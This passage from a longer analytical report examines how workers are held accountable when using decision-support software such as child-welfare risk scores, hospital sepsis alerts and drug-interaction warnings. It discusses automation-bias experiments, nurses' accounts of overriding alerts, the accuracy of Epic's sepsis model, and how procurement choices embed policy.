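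The two lines of evidence conflict less than they appear to, because they compare different people. Feier and colleagues compared someone who delegates to a machine with someone who delegates to a human. Elish compares the operator with the company that built the system and the organisation that runs it. A caseworker who follows a wrong score might be blamed less than a colleague who overrode a correct one, but more than the agency's director or the software firm. Consistent with this, Bernstein's jurors were easier on the radiologist who had agreed with the AI, but half of them still sided with the patient.

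The juror experiments asked only about the doctor, so they cannot show how people divide blame between staff and their employers. Participants who wanted to blame the hospital for buying a poor system had no way to do so. Wiles and colleagues let managers divide responsibility among several parties, but for errors in documents rather than for an injury.

NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims for the health service in England, has received its first claims in which AI may have been a factor, according to a September 2026 article by Daniel Sokol cited in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. The review explains that the law is unsettled because using AI is not yet customary. A doctor may be liable for misdiagnosis if she follows a wrong recommendation, or for ignoring information she had if she rejects a correct one.

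Sokol advises doctors to write down their reasons for accepting a recommendation as well as for rejecting one, and those reasons cannot simply be that the system produced it. The Home Office and Allegheny County asked for reasons only from staff who disagreed with the system. Under Sokol's rule, a doctor who accepted an output she doubted would have to record, under her own name, reasons she did not believe, and she could not easily blame the software afterwards.

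## Does holding staff accountable make them challenge the system?

Employers who think staff accept a system's output too readily often remind them that they are responsible for the decision. The reminder is easy to give, and there is some reason to expect it to work. People are accountable when they expect to have to justify a decision to someone who can reward or punish them for it, and people in that position tend to examine evidence more closely. But in experiments with automated systems, accountable people have sometimes checked more carefully and sometimes behaved like everyone else. In one field experiment, they ignored good advice to look independent. These results are easier to understand if we ask what each group thought it would have to justify.

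### Students and pilots

Skitka used a simple flight simulation to study automation bias in students. Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol lined up with a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. An automated aid announced when something needed a response. The students knew that the aid was sometimes wrong and that the gauges and map were always right, so they could have caught its errors by checking them. In one study Skitka reported to NASA, the aid failed to announce six events, and students missed 2.44 of them on average, compared with 0.18 for students who had no aid. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed 3.92 of them on average.

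Skitka, Mosier and Burdick used the same kind of task in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000) and told some students that they would have to justify their performance. Students who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors, but those who expected to justify their joystick tracking or their speed did not. This makes sense, because a student who has to explain her tracking has reason to watch the target and leave the gauges to the aid.

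Professional pilots responded differently. In *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998), airline pilots flew simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Telling pilots that they would be accountable made no significant difference to their performance, but those who reported feeling accountable for how they used the automation made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) describes the same pattern among students and pilots, and adds that those who felt accountable were more likely to check that the automation was working correctly.

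The link between feeling accountable and checking instruments does not show that making pilots feel accountable would make them check. The researchers found the link by looking back through the results, and they could not assign the feeling at random. Careful pilots may be more likely both to check their instruments and to feel accountable. Airline pilots also answer to employers and regulators, so an experimenter's request to justify themselves may have done little to change how accountable they felt. An experienced caseworker with a supervisor is probably in a similar position.

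Shah and Bliss (2017), in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, asked 52 students to tell friend from enemy in a simulated combat task, with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the worse aid made more mistakes, but this difference disappeared among those held accountable. Shah and Bliss interpret this as an improvement with the worse aid, although the gap could also have closed because accountable students did worse with the better one. Their reading is plausible, since someone who always follows a 60% aid gets four cases in ten wrong and so has more to gain from checking. But the students were split between two aids and two levels of accountability, which leaves too few in each group to rely on this result alone.

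There is little research on this question. In the master's thesis *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, Wilkins (2019) found only two published studies of accountability in people working with automation, the student experiments of 2000 and 2017. Wilkins objected that the researcher present in earlier experiments had acted as an authority figure, which might itself make people more obedient. In Wilkins's own experiment, 40 people played a computer simulation with an automated partner and no authority figure. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half believed that nobody was collecting data. The two groups shared different amounts of resources with the partner and scored differently, but did not differ significantly in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions. This comparison favours finding an effect of accountability, because people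 who think nobody is recording the game have little reason to play it well.

### A warning worked better than a reminder

Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) tested something closer to what an employer might tell its staff in *Check the box!*. They asked 93 people, mostly psychology students, to imagine working in human resources and choose the best five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. A dashboard rated the applicants, but for each job it overrated two and underrated one, whose academic title it had failed to recognise. Participants could find the errors only by opening the applicants' individual pages.

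One group received basic instructions. The second group also read that similar systems had made errors and that it was essential to check all the relevant information. The third read that European data protection law required them to verify the dashboard's assessment, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning.

The warning about errors increased checking on some measures. For the first job, the warned group opened about 15 pages of detailed information, compared with eight in the group with basic instructions. For the second, the warned group spent 32 seconds reading transcripts of applicants' conversations with a chatbot, compared with 15 seconds in the basic group. The group reminded of its responsibility opened about ten detailed pages and spent 18 seconds on the transcripts, and neither figure differed significantly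 from the basic group's.

People who received the reminder agreed more strongly than the others that they had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible for the decision, but their click records show no clear increase in checking. An employer who surveyed its staff after such a reminder might wrongly conclude that it had made them check more.

The study was small, and its data are consistent with the reminder having as large an effect as the warning. The warning made a significant difference on only four of 18 measures of checking, and it did not lead to better choices. All three groups picked more than four of the five best applicants on average, which left little room for improvement. The warned group rated its own decisions more highly than the basic group did, so the warning may have made people more confident without making them more accurate.

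Kupfer and colleagues suggest that the reminder failed because people perform better when they are responsible for how they decide than when they are responsible for the result. This only partly fits their instructions, since the group also expected questions about its reasoning. A simpler explanation is that the warning gave people a reason to think there might be errors to find. A student who believes the dashboard is reliable can feel fully responsible for her choice and still think that accepting its ratings is the responsible thing to do.

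Responsibility may even make people use advice less sensibly. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) cites a 2023 study in which the pressure of responsibility overrode logical reasoning and made people's reliance on AI less appropriate.

### When an evaluator can see who follows the AI

*Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2026), a revision of a 2025 paper, reports a field experiment on whether workers use a system differently when someone who can rehire them sees how often they follow it. Almog hired 450 American freelancers through Upwork, an online marketplace for remote work. Each worker labelled 50 blurred images, choosing from 16 categories such as bear or bicycle. After each choice, workers saw an AI model's answer and, if it differed from theirs, could keep their own or switch. They knew that the AI was right 85% of the time.

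A human resources specialist would then score the workers, and the firm would invite 30% of them back at double pay. Some workers knew the specialist would see only how many of their final answers were correct, while others knew the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. The firm told everyone that the specialist was looking for the workers who would be most accurate at the same task with the same help from the AI.

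Workers switched on 30.5% of images when their reliance was private and 26.2% when it was visible. On images where they and the AI disagreed, the rate fell from 64% to 56%. Overall accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. Workers whose reliance was visible spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no better, and the workers did not get better at spotting the AI's mistakes. When Almog randomly cancelled 14% of the switches in the private group's results, that group's benefit from the AI fell to almost exactly the visible group's level.

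These workers challenged the system more, and the result was worse work. Almog's model explains why. Suppose that the AI is right with probability *κ*, and that a worker thinks her own answer is right with probability *p*. If her evaluator cares only about accuracy, she should switch whenever *p* is below *κ*. If she also expects to lose marks for relying on the AI, she should switch only when

*p* ≤ *κ* − *λ*,

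where *λ* is the penalty for one switch, measured in correct answers.

A later part of the experiment suggests how large *λ* might be. Almog asked rehired workers to score one another's records and paid them more for picking an accurate partner. They still took off 0.36 points for each percentage point of reliance on the AI, while adding about one point for each percentage point of accuracy. A worker who expected that treatment would have *λ* = 0.36. With *κ* at 0.85, she would switch only if she was less than 49% sure of her own answer. If she was 60% sure, she would keep it, even though the AI was more likely to be right.

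The model also covers the opposite case, in which the evaluator rewards reliance and *λ* is negative. The worker can then follow the AI even when she is more confident in her own answer. With *λ* at −0.1, she would switch unless she was more than 95% sure she was right, so a worker who was 90% sure would comply against her own judgement. Accuracy falls whether *λ* is positive or negative, because the evaluator has given her a reason to care about something other than being right.

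Almog thinks workers feared that relying on the AI would suggest a lack of confidence in their own judgement. At the end of the job, they chose whether their public feedback would mention their confidence in their judgement, their effort or their skill. Only 11.9% of the private group chose confidence, compared with 25.8% of the visible groups, who expected the feedback to disclose whether they had used the AI more than average. The instructions had also reminded them that heavy use might worry future employers, which probably encouraged them to think about their image. But this reminder came after the labelling, so it cannot explain why they had switched less.

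In Kremer's laboratory experiment, managers took the opposite attitude and cut the bonuses of people who departed from an AI's advice. One possible reason is that those managers were judging single decisions, whereas Almog's evaluators saw only overall rates. Managers may question the risk an employee took in a single override, but when they see a high rate of acceptance, they may wonder what the employee contributes. This difference cannot be the whole explanation, because staff in Allegheny County felt pressure to follow the score even though the monthly meetings there also dealt with overall rates.

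What staff think their evaluators want probably matters more. The freelancers had no history with their evaluator, and no official had publicly defended the image classifier. A judge's colleagues might think less of her for always following a risk score, while newspapers would blame her for releasing a man rated dangerous. Concern for her image could make her more or less willing to override the score, depending on whose opinion she has in mind.

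### Accountable for what?

According to a National Academies chapter on the accountability of intelligence analysts, managers can judge an analyst by how she reached her conclusion or by whether it was accurate, and the people she answers to may or may not tolerate dissent. If they do not, she is in practice accountable for agreeing with them. Staff who use a decision support system can likewise be accountable for accuracy, for a sound process, or for conforming to the system.

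The caseworker who thinks a family is safe despite a score of 17 could be held accountable in three ways. If she is accountable for accuracy, her agency will later compare her decision with what happened to the children, so she should follow whichever she thinks is more likely to be right, the score or her own judgment. If she is accountable for a sound process, her supervisor will ask what she read, whom she phoned and how she weighed the score against her visit, even if she accepted the score. If she is accountable for conformity, she will have to explain herself only if she departs from the score, and she can avoid that by opening an investigation without reading the file.

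This distinction largely reconciles the experiments. Skitka's students improved when they had to answer for accuracy, which they could achieve by glancing at a gauge that was never wrong. The pilots who made fewer errors felt accountable for how they used the automation, which is a form of process accountability. Kupfer's participants knew they were responsible, but those who trusted the dashboard had no particular reason to look for errors. Almog's firm asked for accuracy, but its workers expected to lose marks for agreeing with the AI. Nobody has compared all three forms of accountability in one workplace, so this interpretation of separate studies still needs a direct test.

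Accountability for process is not always best. Forecasters who regularly find out whether they were right can learn from being judged on accuracy, and may do better than people judged only on their reasoning. Caseworkers rarely get such feedback, so their agency could more easily judge how they decided than whether they were right.

Even a well-designed review can encourage staff to conform if they think they know what the reviewer wants to hear. Wilkins cites a 1999 review by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, who found that accountability usually helps most when people learn of it before they decide and do not know their audience's views. When they know those views, the easiest way to prepare a justification is to agree with them. Wilkins points out that workers in real organisations usually know whom they answer to. If an agency has chosen a risk score, paid for it and defended it in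 public, its staff also have a good idea of its views. Adopting the system can therefore change how accountability affects staff, even if the supervisor who reads the files is open-minded.

### Auditing only the overrides

Many agencies review overrides but not acceptances. Managers may intend this as accountability for process, but it applies only to staff who disagree with the system, so it mainly creates accountability for conformity.

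Suppose an agency's software produces 200 high scores in a month, of which 20 are wrong. Staff override 16 scores, 10 that were wrong and 6 that were right. An auditor reads all 16 overrides and judges each one correctly. The table compares this with what would happen if staff accepted every score.

| | Staff override 16 scores | Staff accept every score |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong scores that staff accept | 10 | 20 |
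| Correct scores that staff override | 6 | 0 |
| All wrong decisions | 16 | 20 |
| Wrong decisions that the auditor finds | 6 | 0 |

If staff stopped overriding, the agency would make four more wrong decisions a month, but the errors recorded in its audit would fall from six to none. This could happen even if the auditor had nothing against overrides. Because only overrides were checked, every mistake on file would be an override, and managers and staff could reasonably conclude from the files that mistakes come from overriding.

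The managers do have a reason to focus on overrides, since checking them is an efficient way to find mistakes. In this example, the auditor finds a mistake in about three of every eight overrides. Only ten of the 184 acceptances are mistaken, so she would have to read about 18 of them to find one. If an agency with a small audit team only wants to find as many mistakes as possible, it is right to spend the team's time on overrides.

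But staff also learn from the audit what they will have to answer for. If the agency mixed even a few randomly chosen acceptances into the files it audits, and asked the same questions about them, a caseworker could no longer avoid scrutiny by following the score. She would have a reason to open the file before accepting a score of 17. The reviewer would have to look at how she decided and ignore how often she agreed with the software. If managers instead treated a high acceptance rate as a sign of laziness, staff might do what Almog's freelancers did and override good advice to protect their reputations.

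When an agency audits only overrides, reminding caseworkers that they are responsible may even make them more inclined to follow a score they are sure is wrong.

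## What happens when a nurse disagrees with a hospital's alert?

A nurse who sees a sepsis alert may have less choice about what to do next than a caseworker who sees a score of 17. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hospitals want to treat it fast. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research that links each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. Hospitals therefore use software that estimates each patient's risk from their records, including vital signs, test results and nurses' assessments. The software displays an alert when the estimate passes a threshold. The hospital's protocol sets out what the nurse must do next, such as drawing blood or starting intravenous (IV) fluids. Some nurses say they need a doctor's approval to do anything else.

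The software company supplies the estimate, and the hospital makes most of the decisions about how to use it. Epic, which makes one of the most popular sepsis models, told Becker's Hospital Review that each organisation chooses the threshold at which alerts appear. The hospital also decides which orders follow an alert and who may depart from them.

### Adam Hart's refusal

A few years ago, Adam Hart was helping out in the emergency department of St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, when an ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's system flagged her for sepsis. According to Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, the charge nurse, who directs the other nurses on a shift, told Hart to take the woman's vital signs and start IV fluids, as the protocol required. Hart examined her and saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone.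 Her kidneys were not working well enough, and he warned that a large volume of fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give it anyway because of the alert, and Hart refused. A doctor who overheard them ordered dopamine instead, which raises blood pressure without the extra fluid.

Euronews' *As AI reshapes patient care, human nurses are pushing back* (2025), written with the Associated Press, tells the same story but says the patient received a slow infusion of fluids after the doctor stepped in. The two versions may describe the same drip, since nurses give dopamine through an IV line. Both seem to rest on Hart's account. The hospital would not discuss the case, and neither article says whether the woman had sepsis. The AI Incident Database (2026) lists the alert's developer as unknown, so readers cannot look up the model's accuracy.

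Hart refused to act against his judgement, but he had no authority to override the alert. The doctor overrode it with a single order. If the doctor had been out of earshot, Hart would have had to go and find one while his patient's blood pressure stayed dangerously low.

The charge nurse's reasons are harder to work out. Perhaps the charge nurse trusted the alert more than Hart's objection, or thought that the low blood pressure was the greater danger. The charge nurse may also have accepted Hart's point about the kidneys but believed that nurses should not depart from a protocol, in which case trust in the software had little to do with the decision. The hospital told Scientific American that AI "supports, not supersedes" the judgement of its staff. It may well mean this, but staff with a protocol to follow can still treat the alert as an order.

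### A blood test at UC Davis

Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, followed an alert she was sure was wrong. She described the case to the Wall Street Journal in June 2023, and Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI* summarises her account. The software had flagged a patient for sepsis, and she thought it had not accounted for his leukaemia. As she understood the hospital's rules, she had to follow the protocol unless a doctor approved an override, and she could be disciplined if she turned out to be wrong. She drew the patient's blood, although this could expose him to infection and add to his costs, and the test came back negative.

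Beebe complied against her own judgement and gave the hospital's rules as her reason. UC Davis described those rules differently, telling the Journal that it recommends the protocol but does not require it, and that a nurse with strong doubts should use her clinical judgement and contact the doctor. It also said it does not discipline nurses for overriding an algorithm unless they do something "blatantly against standards of care".

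If the hospital is right, Beebe misunderstood her position, much as staff in Allegheny County may have feared a limit on overrides that did not exist. But in both her account and the hospital's, a nurse who doubts the alert ends up calling a doctor. The exception for blatant cases is also less reassuring than it sounds, because a nurse who skips the blood test doesn't yet know whether the patient has sepsis. If he does, her decision will look much more blatant afterwards than it did at the time.

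In 2023 UC Davis introduced BioButton, a sensor worn on the chest that tracked patients' vital signs, on a bone marrow transplant unit. Beebe, who is also a union representative, told Scientific American that the alerts were vague and that managers saw nurses who asked questions as resistant to technology. After about a year the hospital dropped the device, saying that its alerts had no clear advantage over existing monitors. The hospital was therefore willing to reject a product, at least during a pilot, but this would not have helped a nurse who had to respond to one of its alerts in the meantime.

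### Epic's sepsis model

Whether Beebe should have been free to skip the test depends partly on how often the alerts are right, so the negative result does not settle it. *Risky Business* (Hwang, 2024), an article in a nursing union's magazine, reports that her unit's alerts came from Epic's record system. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that more than half of US hospitals use Epic's sepsis model.

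Independent researchers published their main criticism of the Epic Sepsis Model after hospitals had widely adopted it. In 2021, a University of Michigan team found that it had missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. Epic replied, in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, that the team had tested a hypothetical configuration with a low threshold and had skipped the tuning that hospitals need to do before switching the model on. One of the researchers said in Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's own analysis wasn't wrong, but that the company defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be useful to a hospital.

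When a later study found that the alerts came late, Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that the researchers had used a threshold several points higher than most of its customers use. Epic had objected to a low threshold in an earlier study. Both objections could be fair, though they seem inconsistent, because a low threshold produces more false alerts and a high one produces later alerts. If a hospital can choose its threshold, it is partly responsible for how often its nurses have to deal with false alerts.

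Researchers usually summarise a model's accuracy with the AUROC, the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who has the condition than to one who doesn't. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. TechTarget reports that Northwell Health researchers reviewed 22 outside evaluations of Epic's prediction tools, published up to August 2025, and found an average AUROC of 0.65 for the sepsis model.

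Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022, which each hospital trains on its own patients. It performs better than the first. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems and reports an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92. But the model produced a great many alerts, most of them still false, and its performance varied considerably between institutions.

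*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* helps explain how a model can rank patients well even though most of its alerts are wrong. When the researchers counted each hospital stay once, the model's second version had an AUROC of 0.86, and 14.5% of the patients it flagged developed sepsis. But the model recalculates its score throughout a stay. When they counted every prediction separately, the AUROC fell to 0.62 and about 4% of alerts were right. Nurses respond to alerts one at a time, so the second set of figures is closer to what they experience.

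At that rate, a nurse who declared every alert wrong would be correct 96% of the time, and she would be dangerous. Drawing blood after every alert is worthwhile if failing to test a patient who has sepsis is more than 24 times as bad as a needless blood test. It almost certainly is. Beebe may therefore have been right about her patient while the hospital was right to want the test. (Her own knowledge of the patient would lower the odds further, and her hospital may still have been using the first version.)

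The balance of risks is different for Hart's patient. An unnecessary blood test is a nuisance, but a large dose of fluid could have seriously harmed her because her kidneys were failing. A hospital could sensibly require the test after every flag and leave the decision about fluids to a clinician who has examined the patient, instead of requiring both under one protocol.

False alerts also take up time. If a nurse spent 20 minutes on each, 24 of them would take eight hours. Nurses still have to watch for patients the software misses. Beebe told Hwang that she had sent people to intensive care without the alert going off.

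Epic says studies in clinical settings have found that its model improved outcomes, according to Scientific American. The model could do so despite a high rate of false alerts, because early treatment for one patient may be worth many unnecessary checks on others. But a nurse can't know from those studies whether the model works in her own hospital. According to the four-system study, hospitals commonly introduce such tools without validating them on their own patients. A nurse may therefore trust an alert because she wrongly assumes her hospital tested the model.

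### What nurses report

Two surveys by National Nurses United, the largest union of registered nurses in the US, give some idea of how often nurses find themselves in Beebe's position. In the earlier survey, of 1,042 nurses, 24% (about 250) said that AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were not in patients' best interest, Becker's Hospital Review reports. Of these, 17% said they could override the algorithm, 31% said they could not, and 34% said they needed permission from a doctor or supervisor. So about 16% of all the nurses surveyed had received such prompts and could not override the algorithm on their own authority. The survey does not show how many of them followed the prompts.

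National Nurses United collected responses from more than 2,300 members for the second survey between January and March 2024. Among nurses whose hospitals use scores to predict a patient's outcome, complications or readiness for discharge, 40% said they could not modify the scores to reflect their own judgement. Among those whose hospitals use devices that assess pain or wounds from images and sound, 29% said they could not change the result. The union's magazine later omitted that the 29% figure applied only to these devices, and reported that 29% of nurses could not override "the system" when they disagreed with it.

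A nurse who cannot change a patient's complication risk score may still be free to check on the patient more often if she thinks the score is wrong. She has less room to depart from a score when the hospital uses it to make decisions she does not control, such as staffing. Half of the respondents said their employer used software to measure how ill patients were and predict how much nursing they would need, and 69% of those nurses said the results did not match their own assessments. If the software underestimates what patients need, the next shift may have too few nurses even if a nurse disagrees with the prediction. At Keck Medicine in Los Angeles, nurses threatened to picket over a system of this kind, and Hwang reports that management then stated in a memo that only a registered nurse could make the final decision about the hours of care needed.

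The union has a stake in these results. It bargains with hospitals over AI, organises protests against AI, and used the second survey to call for an immediate pause. It surveyed its own members and gives no response rate. Only about 1% of members took part, based on the union's 2023 membership of nearly 225,000 nurses, and members angry about a system were probably more likely to answer. The surveys are decent evidence that some hospitals do not let nurses override software on their own authority, but weak evidence of how many.

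In the second survey, 60% of respondents disagreed that they trusted their employer to put patient safety first when introducing AI. When nurses who feel this way follow an alert, they are more likely to be following protocol or afraid of discipline than confident that the hospital chose well. Newer nurses may be different. Jeff Breslin, who trains nurses in Michigan and is a vice president of the union, told the Journal that nurses who grew up with digital technology often trust the algorithm over their own observations. That would be automation bias, and a right to override would do little to reduce it.

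In November 2026, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, published *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026). The report draws on focus groups with nurses, a workshop, and news and industry sources. It opens with Susan, a fictional nurse whose day combines the experiences of real nurses. In a single shift she deals with at least eight kinds of AI, and she has spent the week failing to find anyone with the power to override the scheduling software. Her situation is more extreme than Hart's, since he had a doctor nearby who could change the order.

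Wells and Park also write that hospitals often expect nurses to use untested tools with "no guidance about who is responsible when a tool makes an error". But they support this with the union's second survey and the Scientific American article, so it should not count as separate confirmation of either. They also leave out older scoring tools that add up points by fixed rules, which makes it harder to tell how much of the trouble comes from AI and how much from protocols. Protocols can restrict a nurse just as much when the score comes from a paper chart.

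Nurses may also suspect that somebody is tracking what they do. In September, Diaz (2026) reported in *AI is making hospital nursing professionals feel watched* that 65% of hospital nursing professionals surveyed described behavioural tracking. Tracking where a nurse goes or how fast she works is different from counting her overrides, but a nurse who already feels watched could easily assume that her hospital does both.

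In its bill of rights for nurses and patients, National Nurses United proposes a right to override AI when this is "clinically appropriate", without the threat of discipline or discharge. This resembles UC Davis's stated policy, since both require somebody to judge the override afterwards. The union's test is whether it was clinically appropriate, and UC Davis's is whether it was blatantly against standards of care.

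A right to override can also leave nurses worse off. The union's director told the US Senate that AI companies and hospitals regularly cite this right to argue that clinicians are liable for any harm, while limiting clinicians' ability to understand or control the software (Castillo (2023), in *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*). She still asked for a legal right to override, along with a rule making developers and employers liable when the software is wrong.

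### Doctors and medication alerts

Hospitals also choose the software that warns doctors about dangerous combinations of drugs, and doctors dismiss most of its warnings. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, pooled the available studies and found an average override rate of 79.8%, with a range of 55.4% to 95.7% across studies. Such high rates are hard to reconcile with any simple claim that staff defer to a system because their employer adopted it.

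Overriding an alert doesn't always mean rejecting its advice. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, examined 7,098 alerts at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, where doctors overrode 92% of them. In 33% of the overrides, doctors gave the reason "Will Monitor as Recommended", and in another 27% they said they would adjust the dose as recommended. These doctors kept the prescription but said they would take the precaution. If we count them as having accepted the advice, doctors rejected about 37% of the alerts. The true figure is probably higher, since a busy doctor may pick whichever reason closes the window fastest.

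A high override rate does not show that doctors are judging well. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the share of overrides that evaluators considered inappropriate ranged from 3.2% in one study to over 90% in another. The usual explanation is alert fatigue, in which people who see too many irrelevant alerts start to ignore relevant ones too. But *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that defined how to measure it. Researchers often treat the override rate itself as a sign of fatigue, which would count a doctor who correctly dismissed 90 useless alerts as fatigued.

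The difference between doctors and nurses seems to depend more on what an alert interrupts than on how frequent or irrelevant the alerts are. Sepsis alerts are also frequent and mostly false, yet Hart's charge nurse insisted on following one and Beebe felt she had to. A drug warning appears after a doctor has decided what to prescribe, so she can dismiss it and carry on with her own plan. A sepsis flag starts a plan that the hospital wrote in advance. To depart from it, a nurse has to stop a process already under way and find a doctor who agrees with her.

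Professional rank makes it harder for a nurse to act on a disagreement. The doctor in Nevada could prescribe dopamine in place of the fluids, which no nurse on the shift had the authority to do, however experienced. Nurses faced this limit long before hospitals had predictive software. When a hospital attaches a protocol to the software's flag, it gives the flag some of the authority of a doctor's order, which nurses are used to following.

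Disagreeing with an alert can take a nurse a long time, even where the hospital asks only for an assessment. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at Kaiser Permanente in Modesto, California, estimates that about half of the alerts from his hospital's central monitoring team are false, but hospital policy requires bedside staff to evaluate every one. He told Hwang that he could spend nearly an hour following up false alerts, because he has to call the attending doctor and both of them then write a report. Kaiser says that decisions remain with its care teams. That may be true of treatment decisions, but Mitchell cannot choose to skip the follow-up.

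Ignoring a sepsis alert can also do more harm than ignoring a drug interaction alert. Many drug interactions can be managed by monitoring the patient, as the doctors in Medina said they would do, but a patient with untreated sepsis can die within hours. The experiments with mock jurors suggest that doctors run some legal risk when they reject a system's advice. Still, a doctor who dismisses a warning about a mild interaction has little reason to worry about a jury, while a nurse who dismisses a sepsis alert has good reason to fear the patient's death and its legal consequences.

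The evidence on the two professions is not really comparable, though, because the figures for doctors come from computer logs, while the evidence about nurses comes from interviews and union surveys. Nurses may ignore many sepsis alerts without telling a journalist. Ray and colleagues also included only reviews of alerts that clinicians were free to respond to as they saw fit. This excludes alerts like Beebe's, so the research was likely to find people who felt able to override an alert. Even in that research, the employer has some influence. Hospital staff whom Newton et al. (2026) interviewed named institutional norms and expectations among the causes of alert fatigue, along with the design of the alerts and the amount of information.

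A better comparison would keep the profession and the software the same and change only what happens after an alert. Some hospitals already use alerts that do not start treatment. At Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, managers told nurses that a new warning system was meant to support their judgement, and a high score prompts them to work out what is wrong with the patient. In the two children's emergency departments studied in *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025), a sepsis alert on the nurse's screen prompts staff to meet briefly about the patient. Under a rule like that, Hart would probably have discussed the woman's kidneys with a doctor before anyone told him to start the fluids.

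## How does the way a system is bought limit later disagreement?

A caseworker with a right to override can disagree with the score for one family, but she can't change which outcome the software predicts, how high a score must be before the agency acts, or how many minutes she has for each referral. Other people usually decide these things before she starts using the system, when they choose it and agree the contract.

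The outcome a system predicts affects what counts as disagreeing with it. Allegheny County's tool predicts whether a child will be removed from home over the next two years, but a call screener wants to know whether the child is in danger now. A removal can be likely even when there is no immediate danger. If a supervisor then overrides the default of investigating, the county logs a departure from the tool, even though she may think the prediction is accurate. The choice of prediction also affects which targets managers can set. For example, naviHealth could hold staff to a length of stay because its software predicted one.

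A threshold contains a judgement about which mistakes are worse. Suppose that missing a child in danger does harm *M*, a needless investigation does harm *F*, and *p* is the chance that the child is in danger. Investigating is worthwhile if

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

A 10% risk threshold for investigating a family suits someone who thinks a missed child is nine times as bad as a needless visit. A caseworker who thinks it is four times as bad would choose 20%. She can accept the software's estimate that a family's risk is 15% and still think the agency is wrong to investigate. If the agency kept the software's default threshold, perhaps nobody there ever decided how much worse a missed child is than a needless visit.

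The time that managers expect a system to save can also limit how often staff disagree with it. Suppose a full check of a referral takes 30 minutes and accepting the score takes 10. An agency used to allow 50 hours for every 100 referrals, and it buys the software to halve that. In 25 hours, staff can fully check 25 referrals if they accept the scores on the other 75. They may still override any score, but they no longer have time to look for a reason to do so on most referrals.

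### Policy without a policy procedure

*Procurement as Policy* (Mulligan and Bamberger, 2019) argues that choices like these are policy, and that American agencies make them without the procedures that policy normally requires. A federal agency that writes a new rule generally has to announce it and invite comments, but contracts are exempt. Purchasing law has its own procedures, but they are meant to protect things like price, competition and fair bidding, and generally only a losing bidder can challenge the result. An agency can therefore buy a system that favors false alarms over missed cases, or the reverse, without anyone there having discussed that preference.

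Mulligan and Bamberger give an example from the US food stamp programme. In 2002 the Department of Agriculture disqualified several grocery stores that served mainly Muslim East African communities, after software flagged their sales as a sign of fraud. The stores had rung up large purchases minutes apart, many of them for round dollar amounts. The innocent explanation was that women from these communities often shopped in groups of two or three, ordered meat by the dollar instead of the pound, and sometimes bought a whole goat to freeze. Mulligan and Bamberger point out that using one model of normal shopping for the whole country was a policy decision.

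An official who knew the neighbourhood could have objected to the result for one store, but she would have had to repeat the objection for every similar store. A manager counting overrides might then have thought she kept disagreeing with the software, when she had only one disagreement, with its design.

Mulligan and Bamberger's main example is COMPAS, software that Wisconsin bought to estimate whether offenders will commit further crimes. A defendant named Loomis challenged its use in his sentencing, and the case reached the state's Supreme Court. No court ever established how the software used gender, and they found no evidence that the state had considered the question when it bought the system. Wisconsin had learned from a report that it needed to test the software on its own population, but it had not done so when the court sentenced Loomis. The Supreme Court allowed judges to keep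 considering the scores, as long as they received a warning about the software's secrecy and the missing test.

A judge who reads a warning of this kind knows to be careful but not what to be careful about. Suppose she wants to discount a high score because all the defendant's arrests date from his teens. If she doesn't know how the software treats age, she can't tell whether the score already accounts for this, and she may count the same fact twice.

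Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to bring in technical experts, involve the public and give reasons for their design choices. They also propose "contestable design", which would show users the value judgements built into a system and let them challenge these as the system develops. The case for contestable design is strongest for staff, because openness towards the public doesn't necessarily extend to them. In a study that Mulligan and Bamberger cite, Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman requested records about six algorithmic programs from 42 agencies in 23 states. Only Allegheny County supplied both its algorithm and substantial detail about how it was developed. Yet the county told its call screeners little about how the tool worked.

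Buyers make some of the policy choices in a decision support system. Hospitals, for example, set the threshold for Epic's sepsis alerts, so a nurse who thinks the threshold is too low disagrees with her own employer, who could change it. Mulligan and Bamberger therefore go too far when they write that "governments play no role in setting important policy".

### What buyers could find out

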